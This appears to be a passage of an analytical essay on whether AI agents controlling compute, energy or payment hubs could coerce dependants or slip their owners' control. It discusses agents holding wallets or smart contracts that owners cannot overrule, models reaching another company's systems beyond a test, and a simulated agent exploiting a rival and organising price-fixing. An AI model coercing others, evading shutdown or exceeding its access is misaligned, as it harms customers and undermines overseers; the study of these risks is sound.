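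An AI agent that ran a payment hub could apply this reasoning precisely, estimating how well each customer could do without the hub and keeping its demands just low enough that leaving was not worthwhile. Its leverage would then last much longer than that of a state that made large, clumsy demands. But once a customer had let its own system decay, the agent could take 60 instead of 20, and because it could change its terms every hour, it would find it hard to promise convincingly that it never would. Customers that calculated equally well would therefore pay to maintain their own systems, unless something other than the agent's promise limited what it could demand.

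## Whether compute, energy and finance will run through hubs

Whether an agent has a good exit option from its suppliers of compute, energy and finance depends on the suppliers' market shares, how long a substitute takes to build, and how long the agent can last on what it already has.

### Chipmaking

The most advanced chips have circuits so fine that manufacturers print them with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. ASML delivered 44 in 2025 and aims to reach 80 a year by 2028, according to ITdaily's *ASML aims to produce 60 EUV machines in 2026*. Even with its existing expertise, ASML needs about three years to nearly double its output.

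China has a strong reason to build its own EUV machines because it cannot buy ASML's. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes a prototype in Shenzhen that produces EUV light but had not printed a chip by August 2026. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people who know the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. One team working on the light source had reached about 100 watts, while ASML's machines run at about 600. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that a Shanghai startup has promised a commercial light source within three to five years, but that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within a decade. Even on the earliest of these dates, a buyer that lost access to ASML today would wait years for a replacement.

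China is closer to supplying its own deep ultraviolet machines, an older type that can print fairly advanced chips if the manufacturer exposes each layer several times. A state-owned firm planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the 130 or so that ASML installs in a typical year. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* notes that the Chinese machines would give the country's chipmakers another source if Western governments tightened their controls. But Tom's Hardware reports that many critical parts still come from Japan, so further export controls could affect these machines too.

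Fabs, the factories that use these machines, are almost as concentrated. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. A new fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. TSMC's newest production lines are fully booked through 2028, and customers have reserved all the output of a planned Arizona fab before construction has begun.

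AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. Only three firms make it, and Akimitsu puts the largest firm's share at about 57 per cent. The memory industry had more than twenty significant producers in the 1990s, but repeated price crashes bankrupted most of them. The survivors are wary of building too much capacity, and the head of one of them, SK Hynix, has said the current shortage could last until 2030.

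Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows why market share is an incomplete guide to a supplier's leverage. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated how much of each component goes to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four leading American designers of AI chips. They took nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, but used only about 11 per cent of the capacity for advanced logic, the part of a chip that does the calculating, over 2024 and 2025. A designer that needed more logic could outbid a phone maker, but it could get more memory only at the expense of another AI chip designer. TSMC's near-monopoly of logic therefore constrained the designers less than the three-firm market in memory did, although Epoch expects logic to become tighter as more AI chips move to TSMC's newer lines.

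The shortage also gives TSMC leverage that its prices do not reflect. CNAS reports that TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, and that it reserves some capacity, even at lower prices, for customers with a long record of steady demand, such as Apple. TSMC could therefore ask customers for something other than money in return for capacity.

### Accelerators and cloud capacity

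Akimitsu cites an estimate that one firm supplies about 86 per cent of accelerators, the finished chips that run AI systems, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes just over 60 per cent of total computing power to Nvidia. Part of the gap probably arises because a measure of chips sold on the open market can miss those that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own chips.

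Google's chips are becoming a serious alternative to Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2023. The world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to about 20 million H100s in May, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But TSMC makes the logic in both companies' chips, and both need memory from the same three firms. An agent that can run on either company's chips has an alternative if Nvidia refuses to supply it, but not if TSMC stops production. Counting suppliers at one stage of the chain can therefore overstate the number of independent alternatives.

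Cloud computing looks more competitive, although the three largest providers have 63 per cent of the general market. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

These firms also appear to have little spare capacity. CNAS found that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than several years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since. Rents for ageing chips rarely rise unless most of those chips are in use. An agent that needs ten chips for an afternoon can probably still find another host within minutes, but one that needs a hundred thousand may have to wait for a new data centre.

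The largest users of compute already buy from several suppliers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main sources of compute, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's. This protects each company against losing one contract, but only to the extent that its other suppliers have spare machines.

Compute is also concentrated geographically. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. An earlier Epoch AI count, which covered only large chip clusters, put about three-quarters in the United States and 15 per cent in China in May 2025. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the two countries control about 90 per cent. These estimates need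 not conflict, because control includes data centres that American firms own abroad.

### Electricity

Unlike chips, electricity is produced all over the world. Thousands of power plants generate it from several fuels, so no country or company could cut off a large share of the global supply. But a data centre can use only the electricity that reaches its site, and one company usually owns the wires that deliver it.

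Marciniak (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that the immediate risk is new demand appearing where the grid cannot serve it. In West London, where data centres had taken up much of the local capacity, some housing developers learned they might wait until 2037 for a connection. In Ireland, data centres' share of electricity demand rose from 5 per cent in 2015 to 22 per cent in 2024. Both countries had electricity, but these parts of their grids could not carry more.

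Building more power plants does not quickly solve this. Akimitsu reports that a typical new generator in the United States waits about five years for permission to connect, compared with under two years in 2008, and that new transmission lines can take four to eight years. The five-year figure covers only generators, but data centres may have to wait for the same lines.

The main Texas grid has only small links to those of neighbouring states, and a developer there has no second operator to apply to. A pause on data-centre connections, such as the one in Texas in August 2026, does little harm to an agent whose data centre is already running. It holds back agents that planned to expand and makes existing connections more valuable, because newcomers may have to rent space from the firms that have them. Whoever can pause the queue can use that power to coerce applicants if they can also let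 some of them through. A pause on the whole queue is not coercion, because no applicant can end it by making a concession. A 2025 Texas law also requires large new users to be able to cut their demand when the grid operator orders it in an emergency, which gives the operator some control over data centres after they connect.

A developer that cannot connect to the grid can build in another state or country, or generate its own power. Building elsewhere is easier for computing than for most industries because data travels more cheaply than electricity. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* describes an agreement under which the United Arab Emirates would have a large data centre in France. In 2024 xAI ran its first data centre in Memphis partly on portable gas turbines while it waited for more grid capacity. Ireland now requires new data centres to provide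 generation or storage to match the power they may draw.

On-site generation replaces one dependence with others. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines, and by 2025 their customers were waiting years for delivery. More companies make smaller turbines and engines, but these usually cost more to run per unit of power. Once a turbine is installed, its owner needs the manufacturer only for maintenance and parts, but needs a steady supply of gas, usually from a single pipeline.

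Solar panels need no fuel. Just Security points out that a panel produces power for 25 to 30 years after installation, so a foreign government cannot stop it the way it can stop a tanker. Most panels and batteries come from China, which has leverage over countries that have yet to buy them but much less over countries that already have. A data centre that ran only on solar power would need a lot of land and enough batteries to last through every night and stretch of cloudy days, so few operators would choose this unless they feared a cutoff.

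The 2026 war in Iran disrupted the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil and gas passes, and so tested how far a hub for fuel is also a hub for electricity. Just Security treats the disruption as a warning to any country that runs data centres on imported fuel. Epoch AI judged in April that even a prolonged crisis would probably not derail the growth of compute, though it could slow data centre construction. They can both be right, because most AI compute is in the United States, which produces its own gas. A data centre in a country that imports most of its fuel would be much more exposed to such a disruption.

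### Payments

Earlier cases, such as SWIFT and Iran, have made financial hubs the most familiar kind. Large dollar payments between banks clear mainly through two American systems, one run by the Federal Reserve and the other owned by a group of large banks. A foreign bank without direct access has to go through a bank that has it. This matters far beyond the United States because the dollar is so widely used. In April 2025 it was on one side of 89 per cent of currency trades, according to the Bank for International Settlements.

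The hard part of replacing dollar clearing is getting sellers to accept another currency. China opened a clearing system for payments in its own currency in 2015, but a seller who wants dollars will not accept something else just because the payment would arrive safely. A substitute will therefore work only once sellers want another currency, and nobody can estimate how long that will take in the way they can estimate the time needed to build a chip factory.

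The European Central Bank found that international card networks, chiefly Visa and Mastercard, handled more than three-fifths of card payments in the euro area in 2022. Such networks are easier to replace for payments within one country than for payments abroad. After Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks in 2014, Russia took about a year to build its own network for domestic card payments. When the two companies suspended their Russian business in 2022, Russian cards with their brands stopped working abroad but still worked in Russian shops, because the domestic network processed those payments.

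AI agents may rely more on stablecoins, digital tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar. A program can hold them without a bank account and send them at any hour. Tether and Circle issued more than four-fifths of the stablecoins in circulation in 2025, and both can freeze tokens at a particular address. In 2022, Circle froze tokens at addresses that the US Treasury had sanctioned. An agent that moves from a bank account to a stablecoin therefore avoids the card networks but lets another company freeze its money. Stablecoins also depend on ordinary banks. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 while holding some of Circle's reserves, Circle's token briefly fell below 90 cents.

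Several companies have also written payment protocols for AI agents, meaning shared rules that let an agent pay without a person typing in card details. Coinbase's x402, from May 2025, is among the simplest:

1. An agent asks a website for something, such as a page of data.
2. The site replies with a price and an address for payment.
3. The agent signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin, and sends the request again.
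4. The site, or a company acting for it, checks the payment and settles it, and the site hands over the data.

Google announced its own protocol in September 2025, which covers cards and bank transfers as well. It uses signed records to prove that a person authorised the agent to buy. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published another the same month for purchases inside ChatGPT.

These payment protocols are unlikely to be the hub, because anyone can implement the published rules and an agent can support several protocols for little more than the cost of the software. The companies that check and settle the payments, and the issuers of the money, are more likely to have leverage. If nearly all sites used one company to check and settle payments, that company could block an agent's payments at all of those sites, even though the rules are open.

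Agents that trade with each other can often also rely less on a payment hub by keeping a running account of what each owes the other and settling only the difference. If an energy agent and a compute agent each owed the other 100 at the end of a month, neither would need to pay. This works only while the amounts roughly balance and each trusts the other to pay the difference, so it would not help an agent that mainly sells to strangers.

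### Stocks and flows

A customer's reserves can cover some or all of the wait for a substitute. If a substitute takes $S$ months to arrive and reserves last $R$ months, the customer has to get through a gap of

$$\max(0,\; S - R)$$

months with less than it needs. An agent that owns its chips may have no gap at all. If they will run for another five years and a new supplier needs four years to build a fab, the agent can keep going throughout. With electricity, the substitute may also take four years, but the batteries and diesel on site may last only a day or two.

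| Input | Concentration | Time to substitute | Ease of storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Very high: one maker of EUV machines, one main chip manufacturer, three memory makers | Two to four years or more for a fab; probably longer for EUV machines | Easy: chips run for years after delivery |
| Rented computing | Moderate to high: five firms own 71% of AI compute | Minutes for a small user; possibly years for a very large one | None: unused time is lost |
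| Electricity | Low worldwide, but usually one grid at each site | Four to eight years for transmission; often less for on-site power | Hard: hours or days, or longer with stored fuel |
| Payments | High for dollars, cards and stablecoins | About a year for Russia's domestic cards; unknown for the dollar | Easy, unless someone freezes the account |

A supplier that wants to disable chips already in a customer's data centre needs physical or software access to them, while a grid operator or payment company can cut a customer off by stopping an ongoing service. Chips can also be smuggled, unlike a grid connection. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

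However, a stock of chips protects an agent's survival much better than its position against rivals. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of new AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continues, the world's total stock will grow at about the same rate. An agent that owns a share $s_0$ of it and can buy no more will have, after $t$ years,

$$s_t = \frac{s_0}{2.5^{\,t}}$$

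Without new chips, a 20 per cent share of compute falls to 8 per cent after one year and 3.2 per cent after two. The share would be about 0.5 per cent by the time a new fab opened in the fourth year, even if every old chip still worked. The decline may be faster for work that AI agents do, because new chips suit this work better than old ones and, by another Epoch estimate, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year as a result. The threat to withhold new chips is therefore strong against an agent that has to keep up with competitors, but weak against one that only needs to keep running.

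Memory chips show that stockpiling helps, but only to a point. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before American export controls closed off the trade. The buyers were probably stockpiling. Yet Epoch expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and only about 1 per cent by 2028 if it has no access to foreign memory.

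A stock can also become a flow if its owner needs the supplier to keep it working. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2026, would stop companies from servicing chipmaking machines that several Chinese firms already own. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs have been preparing by using outside engineers and parts from unofficial dealers. An accelerator that needed regular approval from its maker to keep working would make its owner dependent in the same way.

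Renting has a similar effect. A chip that Microsoft owns and OpenAI rents is a stock for Microsoft but a flow for OpenAI. Most users of AI agents in 2026 rent computing or buy access to a model that runs on someone else's machines, so they have little of the protection that a stock of chips gives.

### Forces that could disperse the hubs

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, remove one dependence. A user who can accept somewhat weaker performance no longer needs permission from the developer of a closed model. Woodward and Rogoyski discuss Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In a 32-step test of breaking into a simulated company network, run by British and American government institutes, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the gap on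 such tasks is real but narrowing.

Users of open-weight models still need hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 1,400 gigabytes even if each takes up only half a byte. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so at least five of these chips are needed just to hold the weights, and many more to serve a large number of users. A small data centre could provide five. Open weights therefore help spread computing to smaller hosts, but they do not spread chip manufacturing and may increase demand for chips.

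The effect of cheaper inference (running a trained model) is also mixed. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 chips for its work and better software halves that number every year. After three years it needs 125, which many more hosts could supply. But if its rivals use the same improvement to run eight times as many copies, the agent will need all 1,000 chips just to match them. CNAS finds that efficiency gains have not reduced total demand for compute so far. Marciniak notes that falling costs and rented capacity lower some barriers to entry but do not remove dependence on advanced chips and very large clouds.

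New suppliers may do more to disperse supply. High prices have given every buyer a reason to support them, but Epoch AI reports that some large customers have instead offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, which would add capacity at an existing supplier. Akimitsu's work on minerals gives a better reason to expect dispersal in the long run. China makes about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, but gallium is a by-product of making aluminium, so other countries could produce it if they built the plants. Fabs can in principle be built elsewhere too, and the United States is already getting some from TSMC. However, a TSMC fab in Arizona protects customers from a crisis in Taiwan but leaves them exposed to TSMC's decisions.

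In the market for compute, the forces that strengthen hubs have outweighed those that weaken them. The five largest owners' share of AI compute rose by eight percentage points in less than two years, while the number of good open-weight models also grew. Scarcity helps the largest buyers because they can sign contracts years ahead and offer a chipmaker steady demand. If the shortage ends, smaller hosts may catch up. But the memory industry's boom and bust suggests that a glut could instead bankrupt the weaker suppliers and leave fewer than before.

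Energy and payments may or may not run through hubs. More data centres with their own generators would weaken grid operators, but long waits for turbines would favour whoever had ordered early. Agents can easily support several payment protocols, but they would gain little independence if every protocol moved the same two stablecoins.

To tell whether compute, energy and finance run through hubs in the sense that Farrell and Newman need, we would have to see what happens when a large customer loses its main supplier while others have little to spare. Market shares cannot settle the question. If other suppliers replaced nearly all of the customer's lost supply before its reserves ran out, the lost supplier was not much of a hub, whatever its share. If they turned the customer away, or had to get the replacement from the same manufacturer, grid or issuer that had cut the customer off, the lost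 supplier was a hub. The customer has to be large enough to strain the alternatives, because almost anyone can replace a small order, such as ten chips.

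## Whether the agent, its owner or a state would control a hub

An agent that runs a hub has leverage of its own only if it can keep the hub open or closed against the wishes of its owner and of the state. Suppose an agent that runs a payment system blocks a customer and demands a concession. The customer can complain to the owner, who can restore the account and replace the agent. The threat works only if the customer runs out of time first:

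$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{restore}} > t_{\text{endure}}$$

The left side is the time the owner takes to learn of the block, decide to reverse it, and get the service running without the agent's help. The right side is how long the customer can do without the service. If the owner needs two days and the customer has already paid for a month of compute, the customer can wait. If an agent cuts the power to a data centre whose batteries last ten minutes, and the owner needs half an hour, the customer may have to give in even though the owner would have taken the customer's side. The owner could later undo most concessions, but some, such as deleting a rival's data, are irreversible.

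An agent might come to control a hub by running it for its owner, by holding assets through a company or a cryptocurrency wallet, or by being the model on which many other agents run.

### Running a hub for its owner

For many years, software has allocated cloud machines, set the output of power stations and screened card payments. About every five minutes, the Texas grid operator's program recalculates which generators should run. Such programs solve the same narrow problem repeatedly, so they are not agents in the sense used here. But people already let them make these decisions too fast for anyone to check each one.

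An AI agent that does this work in 2026 uses permissions that its owner grants. An administrator can usually cancel them within minutes, and control-room staff can instruct power stations directly. Until the permissions are cancelled, an agent that needs a person to approve each decision can delay or mislead but cannot close the hub. If the agent has standing authority, it can act before anyone checks its decisions, and the owner then has to reverse what it did as well as stop it.

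### Holding assets through a company or a wallet

Existing law treats AI systems as property, so an agent cannot own a data centre. A company could agree to do whatever its agent decided, which would give the agent practical control of the company's assets. But the directors could withdraw that authority at any meeting. A court could also freeze the accounts by urgent order, which can take a day, and the government that registered the company could dissolve it, which can take many months. The agent would be most likely to keep control if nobody with these powers was paying attention.

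The holder of a cryptocurrency wallet does not have to be a legal person. Whoever has the private key, a secret number, can spend what the wallet contains. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2026) describes toolkits that let agents create wallets and send payments. In 2024 one agent, Terminal of Truths, promoted a token held in its own wallet, and the holding came to be worth more than a million dollars.

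Tether and Circle can freeze the stablecoins they issue, so Marino and Juels go too far when they argue that nobody can freeze a blockchain account or reverse its transactions. Their claim is broadly true of bitcoin whose holder keeps the only key. They also describe other ways people keep some control. A company that stores the key to a custodial wallet can refuse to use it, and exchanges can refuse to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, although an agent could look for an exchange that checks its customers poorly.

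A developer who kept a copy of the agent's key could empty its wallet in minutes. Even if only the agent has the key, it has to store the key on a machine whose owner may be able to read or delete it. Some developers are trying to prevent this by running agents in secure hardware across a decentralised network, where no single host could inspect or stop them. Such agents would be much harder to shut down, but they would still need hosts willing to run them.

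Money alone does not make its holder a hub, since a rich agent can buy compute without being able to deny it to anyone else. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out automatically, comes closer. Marino and Juels write that not even its creator can alter it once it is running. If many agents settled their trades through a contract that paid only the addresses one agent approved, that agent could exclude any of them, and no owner could overrule it. Users could protect themselves by moving to a different contract, which would not require building anything physical. Marino and Juels want researchers to develop kill switches for smart contracts, which would put a person back in charge of such a hub.

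### Being the model that other agents run on

Many agents are software built around a model that another company runs. The software sends the model a request at each step, so a widely used model is itself a hub, and thousands of agents would stop working if it stopped responding.

In 2026 the developer, not the model, controls that hub. Separate copies of a model answer separate requests, and a copy normally has no access to what the others are doing, but the developer can observe them all. Anthropic, for instance, keeps customer data from its model Fable 5 for 30 days to detect misuse.

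A copy can refuse a request or carry it out badly. To exclude one customer everywhere, all the copies would have to recognise that customer and have the same reason to refuse it. They could more easily influence the market without threatening anyone. Since every copy has the same weights, a slight preference for one cloud host, acquired in training, would affect the advice they gave thousands of purchasing agents. The developer could correct the bias by retraining the model, but might take months to notice it.

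Developers routinely withdraw models. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) describes OpenAI's usual procedure, in which OpenAI gave six months' notice and any request to these models after the final date returns an error. Versions that customers fine-tuned on their own data stop working the same day. Customers of a closed model have no saved copy to run elsewhere, so an agent that runs on one can move only by switching to another model, which makes it a somewhat different agent. Open-weight models avoid this problem because users can keep a copy and run it elsewhere.

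### The export directive of June 2026

On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Just after midnight, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the company had disabled both models for everyone.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes an export-control requirement that covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The department did not order a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic announced that it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

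The department based its claim to authority on a 2018 law that lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule that lets officials require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers both uses novel. The department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let it regulate such access. The company complied at once, so an untested claim to authority was enough in this case, although Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs legal authority over a hub.

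Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) calls the order a misunderstanding. The letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said other public models could find them too. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

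Mayer Brown reports that a US company had raised the concern with senior officials. Cyber Security News (2026) names Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency. If that report is right, Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with compute, helped cause the loss of a model without cutting off any chips.

The department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it exempted Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic confirmed that it could supply the model to a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained restricted. On the same day, another developer released new models only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, so officials could also limit access without a formal order. By then a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn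 the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model. This ended the restriction after 18 days and allowed access to return. *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, records the same dates.

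Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that, for countries outside the United States, access to the best models is a privilege that the developer's host state can withdraw in days, even from allies. Businesses and government users in allied countries had lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

The government could order access to stop, but the cutoff was far wider than the order required because Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. With such controls, a later order could cut off foreigners and leave Americans connected. That would harm the United States much less, so officials might use such orders more readily.

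### OpenAI and Cursor

Two months later a company threatened a cutoff for its own reasons. Cursor is a programming tool that offers models from several developers. On 14 August 2026 SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, completed its purchase of Cursor for 60 billion dollars. On 28 August OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any new models before then.

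OpenAI's contract let it cancel within a limited period after a change of owner, and it gave the longest notice allowed, 76 days. Its stated reason was distrust. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. SpaceX now owned both Twitter and xAI. According to the consultancy IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), the withdrawal would also benefit OpenAI commercially by strengthening its own coding tool, Codex.

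Cursor had good alternatives. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that Cursor's chief executive put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5 per cent, although he complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Users could still reach OpenAI's models through their own accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* adds that an Anthropic co-founder promised more compute for his company's models in Cursor.

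The cutoff never happened, and on 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI set no new end date. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build at the end of the month. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement. According to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026), it covers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. OpenAI also announced stronger protections over the use of its models and their outputs, but gave few details. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

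OpenAI may have won those protections by threatening to leave, or may have decided that it wanted the business. According to Clubic, the news site TechCrunch guessed that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped OpenAI would rent its data centres, as Anthropic reportedly does for 1.25 billion dollars a month. Nobody has confirmed either guess. Either way, people at two companies decided whether the models stayed, and the agents working inside Cursor had no part in the decision.

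### What a hub holder itself depends on

If Anthropic does rent from SpaceX, then SpaceX's coding tool depends on Anthropic's models, and those models run partly on SpaceX's computers. An agent inside the tool depends on both companies, on whoever supplies their electricity and chips, and on governments that permit the service. Any of these parties can stop it, though some give much more notice than others:

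| What a customer could lose | Who could withdraw it | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The US government, through Anthropic | Hours |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor, 2026 | OpenAI | 76 days, then an extension |
| GPT-5 and o3, December 2026 | OpenAI | Six months |
| Stablecoins at sanctioned addresses, 2022 | Circle, following US sanctions | None |

Withdrawals came with long notice when a contract or established policy governed them, and with short notice when a government intervened. An agent that coerced others could therefore face quick retaliation from those with power over it. Its victims could ask its owner, its developer, its cloud host or a court to intervene, and the agent would have to defeat or deceive all of them, because its victims would need only one to act.

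This is a good argument that leverage stays with people, but the June case supports only part of it. The government gave an order to a company, which disagreed but obeyed. Nobody had to stop a system that was trying to keep itself running. The hierarchy also protects people unequally. A victim in the United States could appeal to a government that can switch off the leading American models, while one in a country without a major developer, chipmaker or cloud company would have to ask a foreign government for help.

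Agents can also obtain access that nobody meant to give them. Woodward and Rogoyski discuss an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models obtained credentials, found an unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test that OpenAI believed was isolated. They reject the claim that the models went rogue, and blame the people who had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. Even if they are right, an agent can sometimes reach more than its owner has given it permission to use.

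### How delegation could weaken the owner's control

An owner can keep the legal right to replace an agent but lose the practical ability to do so. Suppose a payment company finds that its agent favours one supplier, which costs the company 1 unit a month, or 24 over the two years it plans ahead. In the agent's first year, experienced staff could take over at a cost of 2, so the company would replace it. Some years later, the staff have gone and a changeover would interrupt payments and cost 60, so the company does better to tolerate the favouritism. The company can still switch the agent off, but in Emerson's terms, its dependence on the agent gives the agent power over it.

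The agent's customers would then gain less by complaining to the owner, who might agree with them and still do nothing. A state could face the same problem on a larger scale. In June, the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 included operators of critical infrastructure, for whom a long interruption could be especially damaging. Perhaps the government decided that the cutoff was doing too much harm to continue. It may equally have judged these users safe, or concluded that the security problem was smaller than it first thought. The more essential services run on one model, the more heavily the harm from a cutoff will weigh in such decisions.

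Deeper delegation could also put agents in charge of the layers below. If one agent allocated a data centre's chips, another ran its power supply and a third handled its payments, a government order to stop one of them might have to pass through the other two. Each agent would still have an owner who could intervene. Human control would fail only if several owners found intervention too costly at the same time or the agents cooperated against them. Better technology alone would not cause either, because an owner can pay for a standby agent from another developer and keep staff who practise taking over. Those precautions cost money every year but help only when something goes wrong, so competing firms will be tempted to drop them.

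A grid company could use two unannounced trials in a realistic simulation to test whether it or its dispatch agent would control a data centre's power supply. In the first, the company would order the agent to reconnect a data centre that the agent had a reason to keep disconnected. In the second, it would cancel the agent's permissions and have its staff or another agent restore the supply. If power came back in both trials before the data centre's batteries ran out, the company would still have the leverage. If the agent could delay reconnection until after the batteries ran out, or nobody else could restore power in time, the agent would have leverage of its own, whoever legally owned it.

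## Whether present AI agents exploit dependence

An owner can replace a present-day agent, but the agent could still exploit a dependent rival before the owner noticed. It would have to recognise that the rival needs it, work out what the rival would give up, and have training and instructions that lead it to act on this knowledge. Most of the evidence on whether agents do this comes from a simulated vending-machine business, with some from bargaining experiments.

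### How Vending-Bench Arena works

Andon Labs tests language models by having them run simulated businesses. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the first version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed, for instance because it forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule. A model that loses track of orders is unlikely to spend months making a rival dependent, so the game could hardly test for this behavior until models improved.

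Under the current rules in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with 500 dollars and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, stocks its vending machine and sets prices. It pays 2 dollars a day for its location, and the game ends early if it misses this payment for more than ten days in a row. A supplier may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, so the model has good reason to keep a second one.

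In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email each other and trade, but each is scored on its own final balance. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the models know that their competitors are AIs but not which model runs which machine, because they go by human names.

The competitors can therefore also supply one another. A model can normally buy from a wholesaler instead, so it depends on a competitor only while it waits for a delivery, or if it has stopped looking for other suppliers. In Keohane and Nye's terms, it may be very sensitive to losing a competitor's supply but is seldom vulnerable to it.

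### Selling to a competitor that had run out

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 played against Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Claude World reports that when GPT-5.2, playing as Owen, ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 wrote, "Owen needs stock badly. I can profit from this!" It sold goods to GPT-5.2 at markups of 22 to 75 per cent.

Opus 4.6 clearly recognised GPT-5.2's need and charged for it, but this is weak evidence of coercion. Suppose Opus 4.6 bought a snack for $1 and sold it to GPT-5.2 for $1.75. Opus 4.6 had organised a price-fixing agreement among all four models that set most items at $2.50, so GPT-5.2 could still have made 75 cents on each snack instead of leaving its machine empty. Opus 4.6 used its advantage to charge more, as Wagner's argument predicts, and the account mentions no other demand.

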